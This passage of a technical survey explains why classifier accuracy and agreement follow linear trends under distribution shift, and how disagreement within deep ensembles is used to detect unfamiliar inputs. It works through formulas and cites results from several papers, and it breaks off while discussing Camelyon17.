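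Pretraining can also link the weights to the shift, this time in a helpful way. To model this, Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 training examples from a third source whose class means resembled those of the shifted data. The classifiers became more accurate on the shifted data and less accurate on the original data. Classifiers trained with the same number of extra examples seemed to follow their own line, much as ImageNet-pretrained networks did on iWildCam's animal photographs.

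A change in the shape of the noise breaks the line even when it has nothing to do with the classifiers. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise, which records how strong the noise is in each direction and how its entries vary together. Adding equal noise of variance s² in every direction turns Σ into Σ + s²I, where I is the identity matrix. The squared ratio of a classifier's ID probit accuracy to its OOD probit accuracy is then

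1 + s²‖θ‖² / (θᵀΣθ).

This ratio is the same for every θ only if Σ had the same variance in all directions before the shift. In the simulation, 490 of the 500 input entries had a noise variance of 1/2, ten had a variance of 1/200, and the shift added 1/8 to each. If a classifier with 90% ID accuracy relies only on the noisy entries, the shift multiplies its probit accuracy by √(0.5/0.625) = 0.89, and its OOD accuracy is 87%. If it relies only on the ten quiet entries, the factor is √(0.005/0.13) = 0.20, and its OOD accuracy is 60%. Stronger ridge regularization, which penalizes ‖θ‖², helped on the shifted data because it discouraged large weights on the quiet entries.

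Miller and colleagues tested this explanation on real networks using Gaussian noise, which had produced one of the weakest accuracy lines among the CIFAR-10 corruptions. They compared ordinary noise, which is independent and equally strong at every pixel, with noise of similar magnitude that had the same covariance as CIFAR-10 photographs. Across the same models, R² was 0.44 with the ordinary noise and 0.93 with the matched noise.

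This is unusually direct evidence for the theory, because the researchers changed the property it identifies and the linear fit improved as predicted. But they tested only one corruption, and R² remained below the 0.99 or so reached with fog and the rebuilt test sets. The theory also can't predict which natural shifts preserve the shape of the data well enough. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why fog gives a precise line and Gaussian noise doesn't.

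### Agreement between two linear classifiers

To derive agreement, take two classifiers with weights θ₁ and θ₂ and ID probit accuracies u₁ and u₂. Divide each classifier's score y(θ · x) by its standard deviation. The two scores are then normal with means u₁ and u₂, a variance of 1 and a correlation of

ρ = θ₁ᵀΣθ₂ / √(θ₁ᵀΣθ₁ · θ₂ᵀΣθ₂).

Baek and colleagues call ρ the *similarity score*. It measures how similarly the two classifiers respond to noise, so when ρ is high, both tend to misclassify the same inputs.

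With two labels, the classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. Let B(s, t; ρ) be the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ are below s and t respectively. Then

ID agreement = B(u₁, u₂; ρ) + B(−u₁, −u₂; ρ).

A scale shift of slope m = α/γ multiplies both probit accuracies by m. It leaves ρ unchanged, because scaling all the noise by the same factor doesn't change correlations. Therefore

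OOD agreement = B(mu₁, mu₂; ρ) + B(−mu₁, −mu₂; ρ).

For any set of linear classifiers, accuracy lies exactly on a line of slope m, but agreement generally doesn't, because it depends on three numbers and only two of them shrink.

Two classifiers that guess show the problem most clearly. Here u₁ = u₂ = 0, and a standard formula for normal variables gives B(0, 0; ρ) = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π. Their agreement is therefore

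1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

both before and after the shift, since m times zero is still zero. On the agreement plot, the pair lies on the diagonal. It lies on a line through the origin with any other slope only if its probit agreement is zero, which means 50% agreement and ρ = 0. For example, if ρ = 0.5, the pair agrees on 67% of inputs from either source, but a line of slope 0.7 requires OOD agreement of 62%.

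A small similarity between two classifiers moves their agreement only slightly off the accuracy line if the shift is also small. Baek and colleagues count a pair as on the line if its OOD agreement is within 0.05 probits of the value that the accuracy line gives for its ID agreement. Two guessing classifiers meet this criterion with a ρ of up to about 0.57 at slope 0.9, 0.21 at slope 0.7 and 0.10 at slope 0.4.

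### How similar the classifiers can be

Accurate classifiers have to be somewhat similar, since they are all approximating the same rule. The formulas give the following for two classifiers with 84.1% ID accuracy (u₁ = u₂ = 1) and a shift of slope 0.7:

| Similarity ρ | ID agreement | OOD agreement | OOD agreement required by the accuracy line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 63.3% | 66.8% |
| 0.25 | 76.6% | 68.5% | 69.4% |
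| 0.34 | 78.0% | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| 0.80 | 87.8% | 84.1% | 79.3% |

In this case, agreement matches the accuracy line when ρ is about a third. If ρ is much higher, agreement falls too little under the shift, and accuracy estimates based on it would be too high. If ρ is zero, agreement falls too much. The value of ρ that gives a match depends on the accuracies and on the shift. It is about 0.6 for two classifiers with 97.7% accuracy at slope 0.7, and about 0.23 for the two 84% classifiers at slope 0.4.

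Baek and colleagues summarize the acceptable values of ρ in a fitted formula, which is only a rough guide. By this formula, ρ = 0 is acceptable for the pair in the table, but agreement there is 0.095 probits from the line, almost twice their tolerance. A more complicated formula in their appendix comes much closer to the calculated values.

They then asked whether trained classifiers have the required similarity. They represented a partly trained classifier as a mixture of the best possible classifier θ* and a random starting direction ε:

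θ = aθ* + bε, with a² + b² = 1.

Here θ* and ε have length 1 and are perpendicular, and a rises from 0 to 1 as training proceeds. The researchers call a set of such mixtures a *convex collection*. When the noise is equal in all directions, the similarity of two members is

ρ = a₁a₂ + b₁b₂(ε₁ · ε₂).

The product a₁a₂ comes from what both classifiers have learned from the data, and the second term comes from what their starting points have in common. In high dimensions, two random starting points are almost perpendicular, so the second term nearly vanishes. For two untrained classifiers in 500 dimensions, ρ is within 0.12 of zero with probability at least 95%.

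If u* is the probit accuracy of the best classifier, a member's probit accuracy is au*, so ρ is close to u₁u₂/u*². In the experiments u* was 2, an accuracy of 97.7%. Two classifiers with 84% accuracy then have a similarity of about 0.25, and their agreement is within a point of the line. If the best possible accuracy were 90%, classifiers with 84% accuracy would have to be close to the best one and therefore to each other. Their similarity would be about 0.61, too high for their agreement to stay that close to the line.

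In simulations, logistic classifiers trained by gradient descent from random starting points had similarity scores much like those of the convex collection. Baek and colleagues concluded that the match between the two lines requires several conditions beyond those for the accuracy line:

- Pairs of classifiers must have low similarity for their accuracy, which is easier when the best classifier is very accurate.
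- The shift must be moderate. At slope 0.2, even the convex collection was off the line.
- The noise must be spread over many directions, so that its covariance matrix has slowly decaying eigenvalues (the variances along its main directions).

The third condition matters because ρ depends only on how the classifiers behave in directions where the inputs vary. When Baek and colleagues made the k-th eigenvalue proportional to 1/k², a few directions dominated and similarity scores varied widely. A common measure of effective dimension is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares. By that measure, their 500 dimensions were equivalent to about 2.5, too few for random starting points to be reliably perpendicular.

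These results revise the 2022 conclusion that matching lines are specific to neural networks. Linear classifiers can also produce them if training preserves enough of the random starting point. Ridge-penalized logistic regression has a single best solution, so runs trained to completion on the same data reach the same classifier and make the same prediction on every input.

### Can agreement be on a line when accuracy is not?

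A false positive is a shift on which agreement lies on a line but accuracy doesn't. Baek and colleagues address this possibility with a theorem about a convex collection that includes the best classifier. Suppose that the classifier farthest from the accuracy line lies below it by D probits and has an ID probit accuracy of u_b. They split the distance of a pair's agreement from the line into three terms:

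1. a term that arises even under a pure scale shift;
2. a term that arises because the accuracies are off the line;
3. a term that arises because the shift changes ρ.

The theorem states that, for at least one pair, the size of the second term is at least

[2Φ(m√(u*² − u_b²)) − 1] · D.

With m = 0.7, u* = 2 and u_b = 1, the factor in brackets is 0.77, so most of the accuracy error reappears in agreement. At slope 0.2, the factor falls to 0.27. The proof pairs the stray classifier with the best one. A very accurate classifier's predictions nearly match the true labels, so agreement with it is almost the same as accuracy.

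The theorem bounds only one of three terms, and the other two could cancel it, so it proves less than the guarantee against false positives that Baek and colleagues take it to be. It also measures how far agreement is from the accuracy line, which a user can't see without labels. Agreement could lie perfectly on some other line without giving the user any warning.

Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, found what looks like a false positive in practice. They studied random features regression, in which a network's first layer keeps its random weights and only the last layer is trained. The outputs are numbers, so disagreement is the average squared difference between two predictions. They trained models of different widths on 1,000 examples, then plotted error on shifted data against error on familiar data, and did the same for disagreement.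 Disagreement followed a line on corrupted photographs from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet) and on Camelyon17's tissue slides. The errors showed no clear line on Tiny ImageNet or Camelyon17.

Lee and colleagues explain that a shift can change how labels depend on inputs, which affects error but not disagreement. This result doesn't directly contradict the 2022 findings, which concerned trained neural networks and counted right and wrong answers. But it shows that a straight disagreement line alone is not evidence of a straight error line.

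Their theory also shows how much depends on what the two models share. They proved the following for Gaussian inputs, as the number of examples, input dimensions and random features grow in proportion:

| What the two models share | Features outnumber examples, no regularization | Features outnumber examples, ridge penalty | Examples outnumber features, no regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | exact line | approximate line | no line |
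| Training data | exact line | approximate line | no line |
| Random first-layer weights | no line | no line | no line |

When the line is exact, disagreement has the same slope as error but can have a different intercept. The intercepts can differ because error includes the mistakes that all the models share, and these cancel when we subtract one prediction from another. The intercepts match in the 2025 theory, where random classifiers guess on both sources and both lines pass through the origin.

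In Lee's theory, disagreement between models that share their training data goes to zero as the network becomes infinitely wide, so in that limit the data and the training procedure together fix each prediction completely. Models trained on separate samples still disagree, so they can't all be correct. Two runs on the same data can therefore agree perfectly on a wrong answer.

### CLIP on noisy photographs

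Linear probes are a good test of the 2025 theory because they really are linear classifiers. A linear probe is a classifier trained on the outputs of a network whose own weights stay fixed. Baek and colleagues trained such probes for CIFAR-10 on the features of an open-source CLIP model and tested them on all 19 CIFAR-10-C corruptions. Accuracy and agreement both followed strong lines on most of them. On six, agreement fitted a line noticeably less well than accuracy:

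| Corruption | Accuracy R² | Agreement R² |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Shot noise | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Speckle noise | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Glass blur | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Impulse noise | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| JPEG compression | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Fog, contrast and motion blur (for comparison) | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The researchers then computed the covariance of CLIP's features within each class. Its eigenvalues decayed faster on the six problem corruptions than on the others, as the theory predicts. The fit was also weakest for the largest shifts, those with the smallest accuracy slopes.

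This evidence is weaker than the matched-noise experiment because it is a correlation across corruptions. Four of the six corruptions are kinds of noise, so they may share something else that harms agreement. The failures are at least the safer kind, since a user who checked the agreement plot would be too cautious about shifts where accuracy was still fairly predictable.

The results also show that whether a shift preserves the accuracy line depends on the features as well as the images. The relevant covariance for a network is that of its internal features, which pretraining can change. On Gaussian noise, the accuracy R² was 0.44 for Miller's CIFAR-10 models and 0.93 for the CLIP probes. The two experiments used different models and may have used different noise levels, so the size of the difference isn't meaningful.

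### Accuracy lines without round clouds

An accuracy line doesn't require Gaussian data. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra derive an approximate line from how much the models' correct answers overlap and how evenly the shift changes those overlaps. Suppose three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each is right wherever a weaker one is. The second model gets an extra 10% of the photographs right, and the third gets another 10%. If the shift multiplies the shares of these two groups of photographs by the same factor, accuracy under the shift rises by the same amount from each model to the next, so the three points lie on a line.

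The factors only need to be similar. On ImageNet and its rebuilt version, Mania and Sra measured how much the shift changed the frequency of each pattern of right and wrong answers among three models. With changes of the size they found, a group with a 10% share could end up with anywhere from about 6% to 15%. In the example, this puts the middle model at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two. If the models made independent mistakes, changes of the same size could put it 16 points away.

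Real models come close to the required order. Mania and Sra compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and measured how often the less accurate model was right and the more accurate one wrong. This happened on fewer than 9% of photographs for every pair and on fewer than 5% for about three quarters of pairs.

Overlap alone doesn't guarantee an accuracy line, because the shift could change the two groups very differently. In Mania and Sra's example, the three perfectly ordered models have OOD accuracies of 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle one 20 points from the line through the other two. Overlap isn't necessary either, since even linear classifiers with independent mistakes lie exactly on the line under a scale shift in the Gaussian model. Too much overlap can also keep agreement from following the accuracy line, as the pair with ρ = 0.8 shows. Similarity helps explain why accuracies line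 up in Mania and Sra's theory, but in the 2025 theory agreement matches the accuracy line only if similarity is limited. Mania and Sra leave open whether real models are similar because of their training data, their architectures or something else.

LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, analyze linear models trained with a ridge penalty in high dimensions. They prove that training produces a mixture of the true weights and random noise, much like a member of the convex collection. Varying the loss function, the amount of data or the strength of the penalty changes only the proportions of the mixture. As a result, models with equal ID error also have equal OOD error. If the shift introduces no directions that were absent from training, the relation for two classes is

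log tan(π · OOD error) = log tan(π · ID error) + ½ log k,

where k is greater than 1 if the shift gives more weight to features that the model learned poorly.

LeJeune and colleagues note that this transformation closely resembles the probit, which suggests an explanation for the measured lines. However, it resembles the probit of twice the error, and the predictions differ for accurate models. With k = 5, the formula maps ID errors of 5% and 1% to OOD errors of 10.8% and 2.2%, while the fitted CIFAR-10.1 line maps them to about 12% and 4%. A two-class formula needn't fit ten-class data, but the similar scales are not strong evidence that the model's mechanism produces the measured lines.

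Under the theory, the relation holds for squared error only if the shift favors neither well-learned nor poorly learned features. For logistic loss, which penalizes a classifier for assigning low probability to the correct label, OOD loss may not rise with ID loss even when the relation holds for error. LeJeune and colleagues therefore advise choosing models by their error rate on held-out data rather than their loss.

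### What linear theory does not explain about deep networks

All of these linear models assume a fixed set of features, whereas a deep network learns its own. LeJeune and colleagues' theory allows a different curve for each set of features. They trained several networks to tell even from odd digits in MNIST and tested them during training on ARDIS, a harder collection of handwritten digits. Each architecture followed its own curve, and ResNet50 didn't fit the predicted form well. Yet in Miller's experiments, networks with very different architectures fell on one line on CIFAR-10.2, as did nearest-neighbor classifiers, which don't learn features. The theory doesn't explain why different features so often lead to the same line.

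Checkpoints from a single training run are harder to explain. In the convex collection, two stages of one run have the same starting direction ε, so their similarity is a₁a₂ + b₁b₂. For stages with 69% and 84% accuracy and u* = 2, that is 0.96. Under a shift of slope 0.7, their agreement would rise slightly, from about 85% to 87%, but it would have to fall to 76% to match the accuracy line. The 2022 study found that pairs of checkpoints from a single run did lie on the agreement line for real networks. Deep networks must therefore become less similar to their earlier checkpoints in some way that a straight path from ε to θ* doesn't capture.

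The agreement theory also covers only two classes, where two networks that are both wrong always agree. With ten classes, agreement also depends on which wrong labels the networks predict. And the theory doesn't explain the regular loss-to-loss curves of language models, since it finds no general relation even for logistic loss, the two-class version of the loss those models minimize.

In the convex collection, matching lines are evidence about the data, because the classifiers' similarity comes almost entirely from what they learned. This inference requires unrelated starting points. If every run started from the same pretrained weights, the b₁b₂ term would remain and increase agreement between runs for a reason other than their shared training data.

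## Using disagreement within an ensemble to detect unfamiliar inputs

Agreement-on-the-line describes averages over a whole test set, but people who use a network often want to know whether to trust its answer to one particular input. To decide, they can check whether the members of an ensemble give different answers and, if so, pass the input to a person or a slower method.

### The deep-ensemble procedure

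Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the version that most later work follows:

1. Train M networks with the same architecture on the full training set, each with its own initial weights and data order. The recommended default is M = 5.
2. Give the new input to every network and average the probabilities that they output. If p_m is the list of class probabilities from network m, the ensemble's answer is p̄ = (1/M) Σ_m p_m.
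3. Compute an uncertainty score from p̄ and flag the input if the score passes a threshold.

Each network minimizes a proper scoring rule, a loss that is lowest on average when the network outputs the true probabilities. The usual classification loss is one example. Giving each network its own random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement, made the results worse. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

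Lakshminarayanan and colleagues computed two scores from the averaged probabilities, p̄, so disagreement affects the scores only indirectly, by flattening the average. They used the entropy of p̄, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes, to test inputs from unknown classes. For example, they showed letters to networks trained on digits, and ImageNet photographs of other things to networks trained only on dogs. They used confidence, the highest probability in p̄, to decide which answers to accept, rejecting any that didn't exceed a threshold. They also computed how far the members differed from one another, but only to pick out examples worth looking at.

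### Separating disagreement from shared doubt

An average can be flat because the members disagree or because every member is unsure. We can separate these two causes exactly. The entropy of a list of probabilities is

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k.

Because p̄ is the average of the members' probabilities, its entropy is

H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk log p̄_k,

where p_mk is the probability that network m gives to class k. Replacing log p̄_k with log p_mk − log(p_mk / p̄_k) splits this into two sums:

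H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk log(p_mk / p̄_k).

The first sum is the members' average entropy. The second is the disagreement term, which is zero only if all members output the same probabilities. It is also called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. If we pick a member at random and draw a label from its probabilities, the disagreement term is how much knowing the member reduces our uncertainty about the label. It can't exceed log M.

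Here are three cases with four networks and two classes, using natural logarithms:

| Members' outputs | Entropy of the average | Members' average entropy | Disagreement term |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four give each class 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Two give class 1 99%, two give it 1% | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| All four give the wrong class 99% | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

Suppose four networks each assign probabilities to two classes. Their average is 50% for each class if all four are unsure, but also if two are confident in one class and two are equally confident in the other. A score computed from the average alone can't distinguish these cases, but a measure of how much the networks disagree can. If all four are unsure, the input itself may be ambiguous, whereas a confident split means the networks have learned different rules.

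The disagreement term also avoids the problem that Kirsch and Gal raised with counting different labels, because it is close to zero when every network outputs almost exactly 50%.

Neither the entropy of the average nor the disagreement term can be used to detect when four networks confidently give the same wrong answer. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found a harmless example when they showed letters to networks trained on digits. The networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

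Researchers often call the disagreement term *epistemic* uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that more training data could reduce. They call the members' average entropy *aleatoric* uncertainty, meaning ambiguity in the input itself.

### Why separate runs differ on unfamiliar inputs

Training pushes every member of an ensemble toward the same outputs on the training examples, but members can disagree on other inputs where the rules they learned differ. To see how much these rules differ, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and compared checkpoints from one run with the final networks of separate runs. Checkpoints from one run made similar predictions, while networks with different initial weights made much less similar predictions despite reaching similar accuracy. The weight vectors of these separately trained networks were also nearly perpendicular.

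A curved, low-loss path through weight space can connect two such networks. Predictions still change along the path, so the two networks compute different functions. Fort and colleagues concluded that each random start leads to a different *mode*, meaning a distinct function that fits the data.

They then measured disagreement on SVHN's house numbers, which fall outside CIFAR-10's classes. Five separately initialized networks had a total divergence of 0.384. Five networks taken from a single run scored 0.153, and five made by adding random variation to one trained network's weights scored between 0.034 and 0.155, depending on the method. (These figures sum the members' divergences, whereas the formula above averages them.) On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the advantage of separate runs grew with the strength of the corruption.

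The initial weights contributed more to these differences than the order of the data did. That fits the finding of Apicella and colleagues, although the CIFAR-10 networks in the 2021 disagreement study disagreed about equally often whether they differed in initial weights or in data order. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) cites an earlier finding that runs which separate after some point early in training, and then see the data in different orders, end up connected by a straight line of low loss. An ensemble whose members all start from one trained network may therefore converge on similar functions.

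Separate runs can disagree on unfamiliar inputs, but nothing in the method makes them do so. The ensemble never compares a new input with the training set. The two-weight model from the first section shows what can happen as a result. In that model, the output is w₁a + w₂b, and training leaves w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ = ½ + (u − v)/2, where u and v are the starting weights. Two new inputs give very different results:

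- At a = 100 and b = 100, far from any training example, every run outputs exactly 100. The members agree completely.
- At a = 1 and b = 0, much closer to the training examples, the output is w₁. If the starting weights vary independently with standard deviation s, the members' outputs vary with standard deviation s/√2.

The size of the disagreement here depends on s, the spread the designer chooses for the starting weights. Halving s would halve the disagreement, even with the same training data and input.

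Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) make the same point about engineering models at NVIDIA in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*. They note that disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs, so users have to test whether the ensemble's members respond differently to unfamiliar ones.

### Early tests under growing shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the best-known early comparison of ten-network ensembles with single networks and several methods that need less compute than an ensemble. They tested the methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test photographs altered in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. To measure calibration, they grouped predictions by confidence and calculated the *expected calibration error*, which is the average across groups of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

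All the methods became less accurate and less well calibrated as the shift grew. Their calibration was similar at small shifts, but at large shifts the ensembles had the lowest calibration errors and the highest accuracy. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single network's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out ID data, worked well on the original photographs but deteriorated under large shifts. Five networks gave most of the ensemble's benefit, and using 50 added a little more.

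Results on unknown classes were less encouraging. When networks trained on digits were shown letters, most methods gave confident answers. When CIFAR-10 networks were tested on house numbers, ensembles had high entropy, but temperature scaling had the highest. Yet temperature scaling was less well calibrated than ensembles under strong corruption, so a method can have high entropy on unknown classes without being the best guide to accuracy on corrupted images of known ones.

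### Measurements from 2026

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of this test with a newer setup and reported the disagreement term directly. Its deep ensemble of four ResNet18 networks was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on the original test photographs, the most strongly corrupted versions of those photographs, and SVHN. In the table, the members' average entropy is the difference between the two reported quantities.

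| Test images | Accuracy | Calibration error | Entropy of the average | Members' average entropy | Disagreement term | Disagreement as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 0.007 | 0.136 | 0.099 | 0.037 | 27% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.593 | 0.417 | 0.176 | 30% |
| SVHN | no correct class | no correct class | 0.829 | 0.552 | 0.277 | 33% |

The disagreement term is more than seven times as large on house numbers as on familiar photographs, so it responds to unfamiliar inputs. But the members' own entropy rises almost as steeply, so disagreement's share of total entropy grows only from 27% to 33%. About two thirds of the rise in total entropy comes from the individual members' less confident predictions.

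The ensemble's uncertainty also does not rise as far as it could on unfamiliar inputs. On images for which every answer is wrong, its entropy reaches only 0.83, while giving all ten classes equal probability would produce 2.30. On the corrupted photographs, its confidence differs from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 32 points for a single network.

Zamyatin and colleagues use the top averaged probability for detection, not the disagreement term. They report the *AUROC*, the chance that a random CIFAR-10 photograph gets a higher confidence than a random SVHN image, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They also count how many SVHN images pass a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs.

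| Method | Disagreement term on SVHN | AUROC | SVHN images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | none | 0.893 | 31.8% |
| Dropout left on, four passes | 0.122 | 0.884 | 32.4% |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.010 | 0.888 | 29.7% |
| BatchEnsemble, kernel version | 0.043 | 0.911 | 23.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.277 | 0.924 | 19.9% |

BatchEnsemble is a smaller alternative in which the members share one set of weights, and each member rescales them with a few numbers of its own. The whole BatchEnsemble has 11.2 million parameters, compared with 44.7 million for the deep ensemble. Its members agree almost completely on house numbers, while the deep ensemble's members do not. Both ensembles use the same architecture and training data, so the data can't explain this difference. BatchEnsemble's members agree because they share nearly all their weights, so their agreement is not a sign that the input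 is familiar.

Detection performance is only loosely related to the amount of disagreement. Dropout left on after training produces 12 times as much disagreement as ordinary BatchEnsemble but detects house numbers no better. The kernel version of BatchEnsemble, which individually rescales the weights in the network's image filters, has less than a sixth of the deep ensemble's disagreement, but its acceptance rate is within about three points of the deep ensemble's. Its members are individually less confident, which lowers the score even without disagreement.

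The deep ensemble's advantage over a single network may also be partly due to differences in training. Its members have an average entropy of 0.099 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.073 for the single network. These figures should nearly match if the members and the single network were the same kind of network.

### Car bodies that the networks had not seen

Tangsali and colleagues tested ensembles on a regression task, in which the outputs are numbers. Five networks predicted air pressure and friction over the surface of a car, in place of a slow simulation. They trained the networks only on Fastbacks, cars whose roofs slope down to the tail. They then tested them on 100 Fastbacks, 100 Notchbacks, which have a fairly similar shape, and 100 Estatebacks, which have a blunter rear. A car's uncertainty score is the spread of the five predictions, averaged over its surface.

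| Car body | AUROC, compared with Fastbacks | Growth in predicted uncertainty (pressure) | Growth in error (pressure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notchback | 0.562 | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Estateback | 0.883 | 10.8% | 34.6% |

The ensemble can't reliably tell Notchbacks from Fastbacks, but this does little harm because the networks are nearly as accurate on Notchbacks. Estatebacks are a more serious problem. The ensemble detects most of them as unusual, but its uncertainty grows only about a third as much as its error. The raw uncertainties were also too small overall, which multiplying them all by a constant can correct, but the growth would still be too slow.

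The researchers also tested a Gaussian process, which explicitly compares inputs with the training data by measuring the distance between an input's internal features and a set of learned reference points. Its uncertainty, which depends on this distance, gave an AUROC of 0.452 for Notchbacks and 0.684 for Estatebacks, lower than the ensemble's on both. Such a comparison works only if the network's features preserve the differences between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

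### The case for one larger network

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) accept that ensembles improve on their individual members. They argue that disagreement isn't responsible for the improvement in uncertainty estimates and that a larger single network can match this improvement.

To measure this, they use a second way of splitting uncertainty. Let U(p) = 1 − Σ_k p_k², which is the chance that two labels drawn from p differ. Then

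U(p̄) = variance between members + members' average U.

When two of four networks give class 1 a probability of 99% and the other two give it 1%, U(p̄) is 0.5, the average of the members' own U values is 0.02, and the variance is 0.48. If disagreement were a separate sign of unfamiliarity, OOD inputs should have more variance than ID inputs even when the members' average U is the same.

The researchers compared ten CIFAR-10 ensembles and three ImageNet ensembles on rebuilt, corrupted and differently sourced photographs. Variance was higher on the OOD photographs overall, but among photographs with the same average U, the difference was at most a few percentage points. The test could have come out differently, since on a small artificial problem an exact Gaussian process had much higher variance away from its training data, even at equal levels of the other uncertainty.

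This result is consistent with the 2026 measurements, in which disagreement's share stayed steady. If disagreement rises together with the members' own uncertainty, measuring it as well adds little to detecting a shift. Abe and colleagues therefore advise caution about treating ensemble variance as epistemic uncertainty.

The variance also has a precise meaning for accuracy. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label. The ensemble's Brier score is the squared bias of its members, so the earlier split into squared bias and variance gives, for any input,

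members' average Brier score − ensemble's Brier score = variance between members.

Disagreement therefore equals the improvement from averaging. To see whether a larger network improves on the same inputs, the researchers compared an ensemble of four ResNet18 networks with one wider network that performs about as well. The ensemble's improvement over a single ResNet18 on each photograph had a correlation with the wider network's improvement of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

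Some of this correlation is inevitable, because both improvements are measured from the same small network and so are larger on photographs where that network does unusually badly. In the more informative comparison with controls, the improvements were about as similar as one would expect from two equally good ensembles, so the ensemble had no special advantage on particular photographs.

Ensembles also fall on the accuracy line. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Abe and colleagues plotted ensembles alongside single models, many of them from the collection that Miller and colleagues used. The coefficients of the two trend lines differed by at most 1%. Ensembles were more accurate on shifted photographs, but only by as much as their higher in-distribution accuracy predicted. Ensembles that combined different architectures did not rise above the line.

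Earlier results from Ovadia and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Abe and colleagues. To check whether ensembles do better only because they are larger, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their single networks. This did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium and strong shifts. But the wider networks had only about four times as many weights as the originals, while an ensemble of ten has ten times as many, and the researchers did not choose the wider networks to match the ensemble's ID accuracy. The two studies are compatible if only some larger networks match an ensemble. Abe and colleagues concede that such networks aren't always easy to find.

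The objection is also weaker for inputs from unknown classes. All the OOD photographs in the 2022 study show classes the networks had learned, so the study doesn't test whether disagreement helps with letters shown to digit networks or house numbers shown to CIFAR-10 networks. The 2026 study does include house numbers, but its single network is only the size of one ensemble member, so the study can't show whether a larger network would match the ensemble. Although disagreement adds little once we know the members' average uncertainty, we need several members to measure that average, because a single network gives only a noisy estimate of it.

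### Flagging one input and detecting a shifted batch

A detector for single inputs can make two kinds of error. A false alarm flags a familiar input, and a miss accepts an unfamiliar one. Raising the confidence threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms. AUROC summarizes the trade-off over all thresholds, but a user has to choose one. (Published names can be confusing here. Zamyatin and colleagues treat familiar images as the positive class, so their "false-positive rate" is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector misses.)

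At the threshold in their study, the deep ensemble flags 5% of CIFAR-10 photographs and about 80% of house numbers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are house numbers and the rest are CIFAR-10 photographs. The ensemble then flags about 80 house numbers and 495 photographs, so only about 14% of its flags are correct, because house numbers are rare. If half the inputs were house numbers, about 94% of the flags would be correct.

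Detecting that a whole batch has shifted is a different task from flagging single inputs, because the detector makes one decision per batch. Its false-alarm rate is the share of unshifted batches it flags, and its *power* is the share of shifted batches it flags. Both depend on batch size, and a score that is nearly useless for a single input can work well for a large batch.

Suppose that an ensemble flags 5% of familiar inputs and that a mild shift raises this to 10%. A single flag then says little about whether the input comes from the shifted source. If we count flags over a batch of independent inputs, we get:

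| Batch size | Alarm if at least | False alarms | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 flags | 2.8% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 65 flags | about 2% | over 99.9% |

The batch test is less suited to detecting a few very unusual inputs. If 10 of the 1,000 inputs are house numbers and the rest are ordinary photographs, the expected number of flags rises only from 50 to about 57. The batch test then raises an alarm about 16% of the time, even though the single-input detector would flag eight of the ten house numbers.

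These calculations assume independent inputs, but successive frames from one camera tend to trigger flags together, which makes false alarms more common than the table shows. A batch alarm doesn't identify which inputs are unfamiliar or show that accuracy has fallen.

In the car experiment, the signal is weak enough that detecting it can take many inputs. With 100 Notchbacks and 100 Fastbacks, the 95% interval for the AUROC runs from 0.480 to 0.641, which includes 0.5, the value for guessing. If the true value is 0.562, about 400 cars of each type would put it three standard errors above 0.5. An engineer could then be fairly sure that the two groups differ, but could still barely tell whether any one car was a Notchback.

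## Shifts on which equally accurate networks differ

An engineer who knows that a batch has shifted still doesn't know how far accuracy has fallen. The accuracy line predicts the drop to within a point or two on CIFAR-10.1 and similar shifts, but it is almost useless for this on Camelyon17-WILDS. That dataset contains images of small patches of tissue from breast cancer patients, and a network has to decide whether each patch contains tumor. The OOD patches come from a hospital that isn't in the training data, and they look different mainly because hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently.

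Miller and colleagues trained many neural networks and random features models on this task from scratch, with various seeds. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

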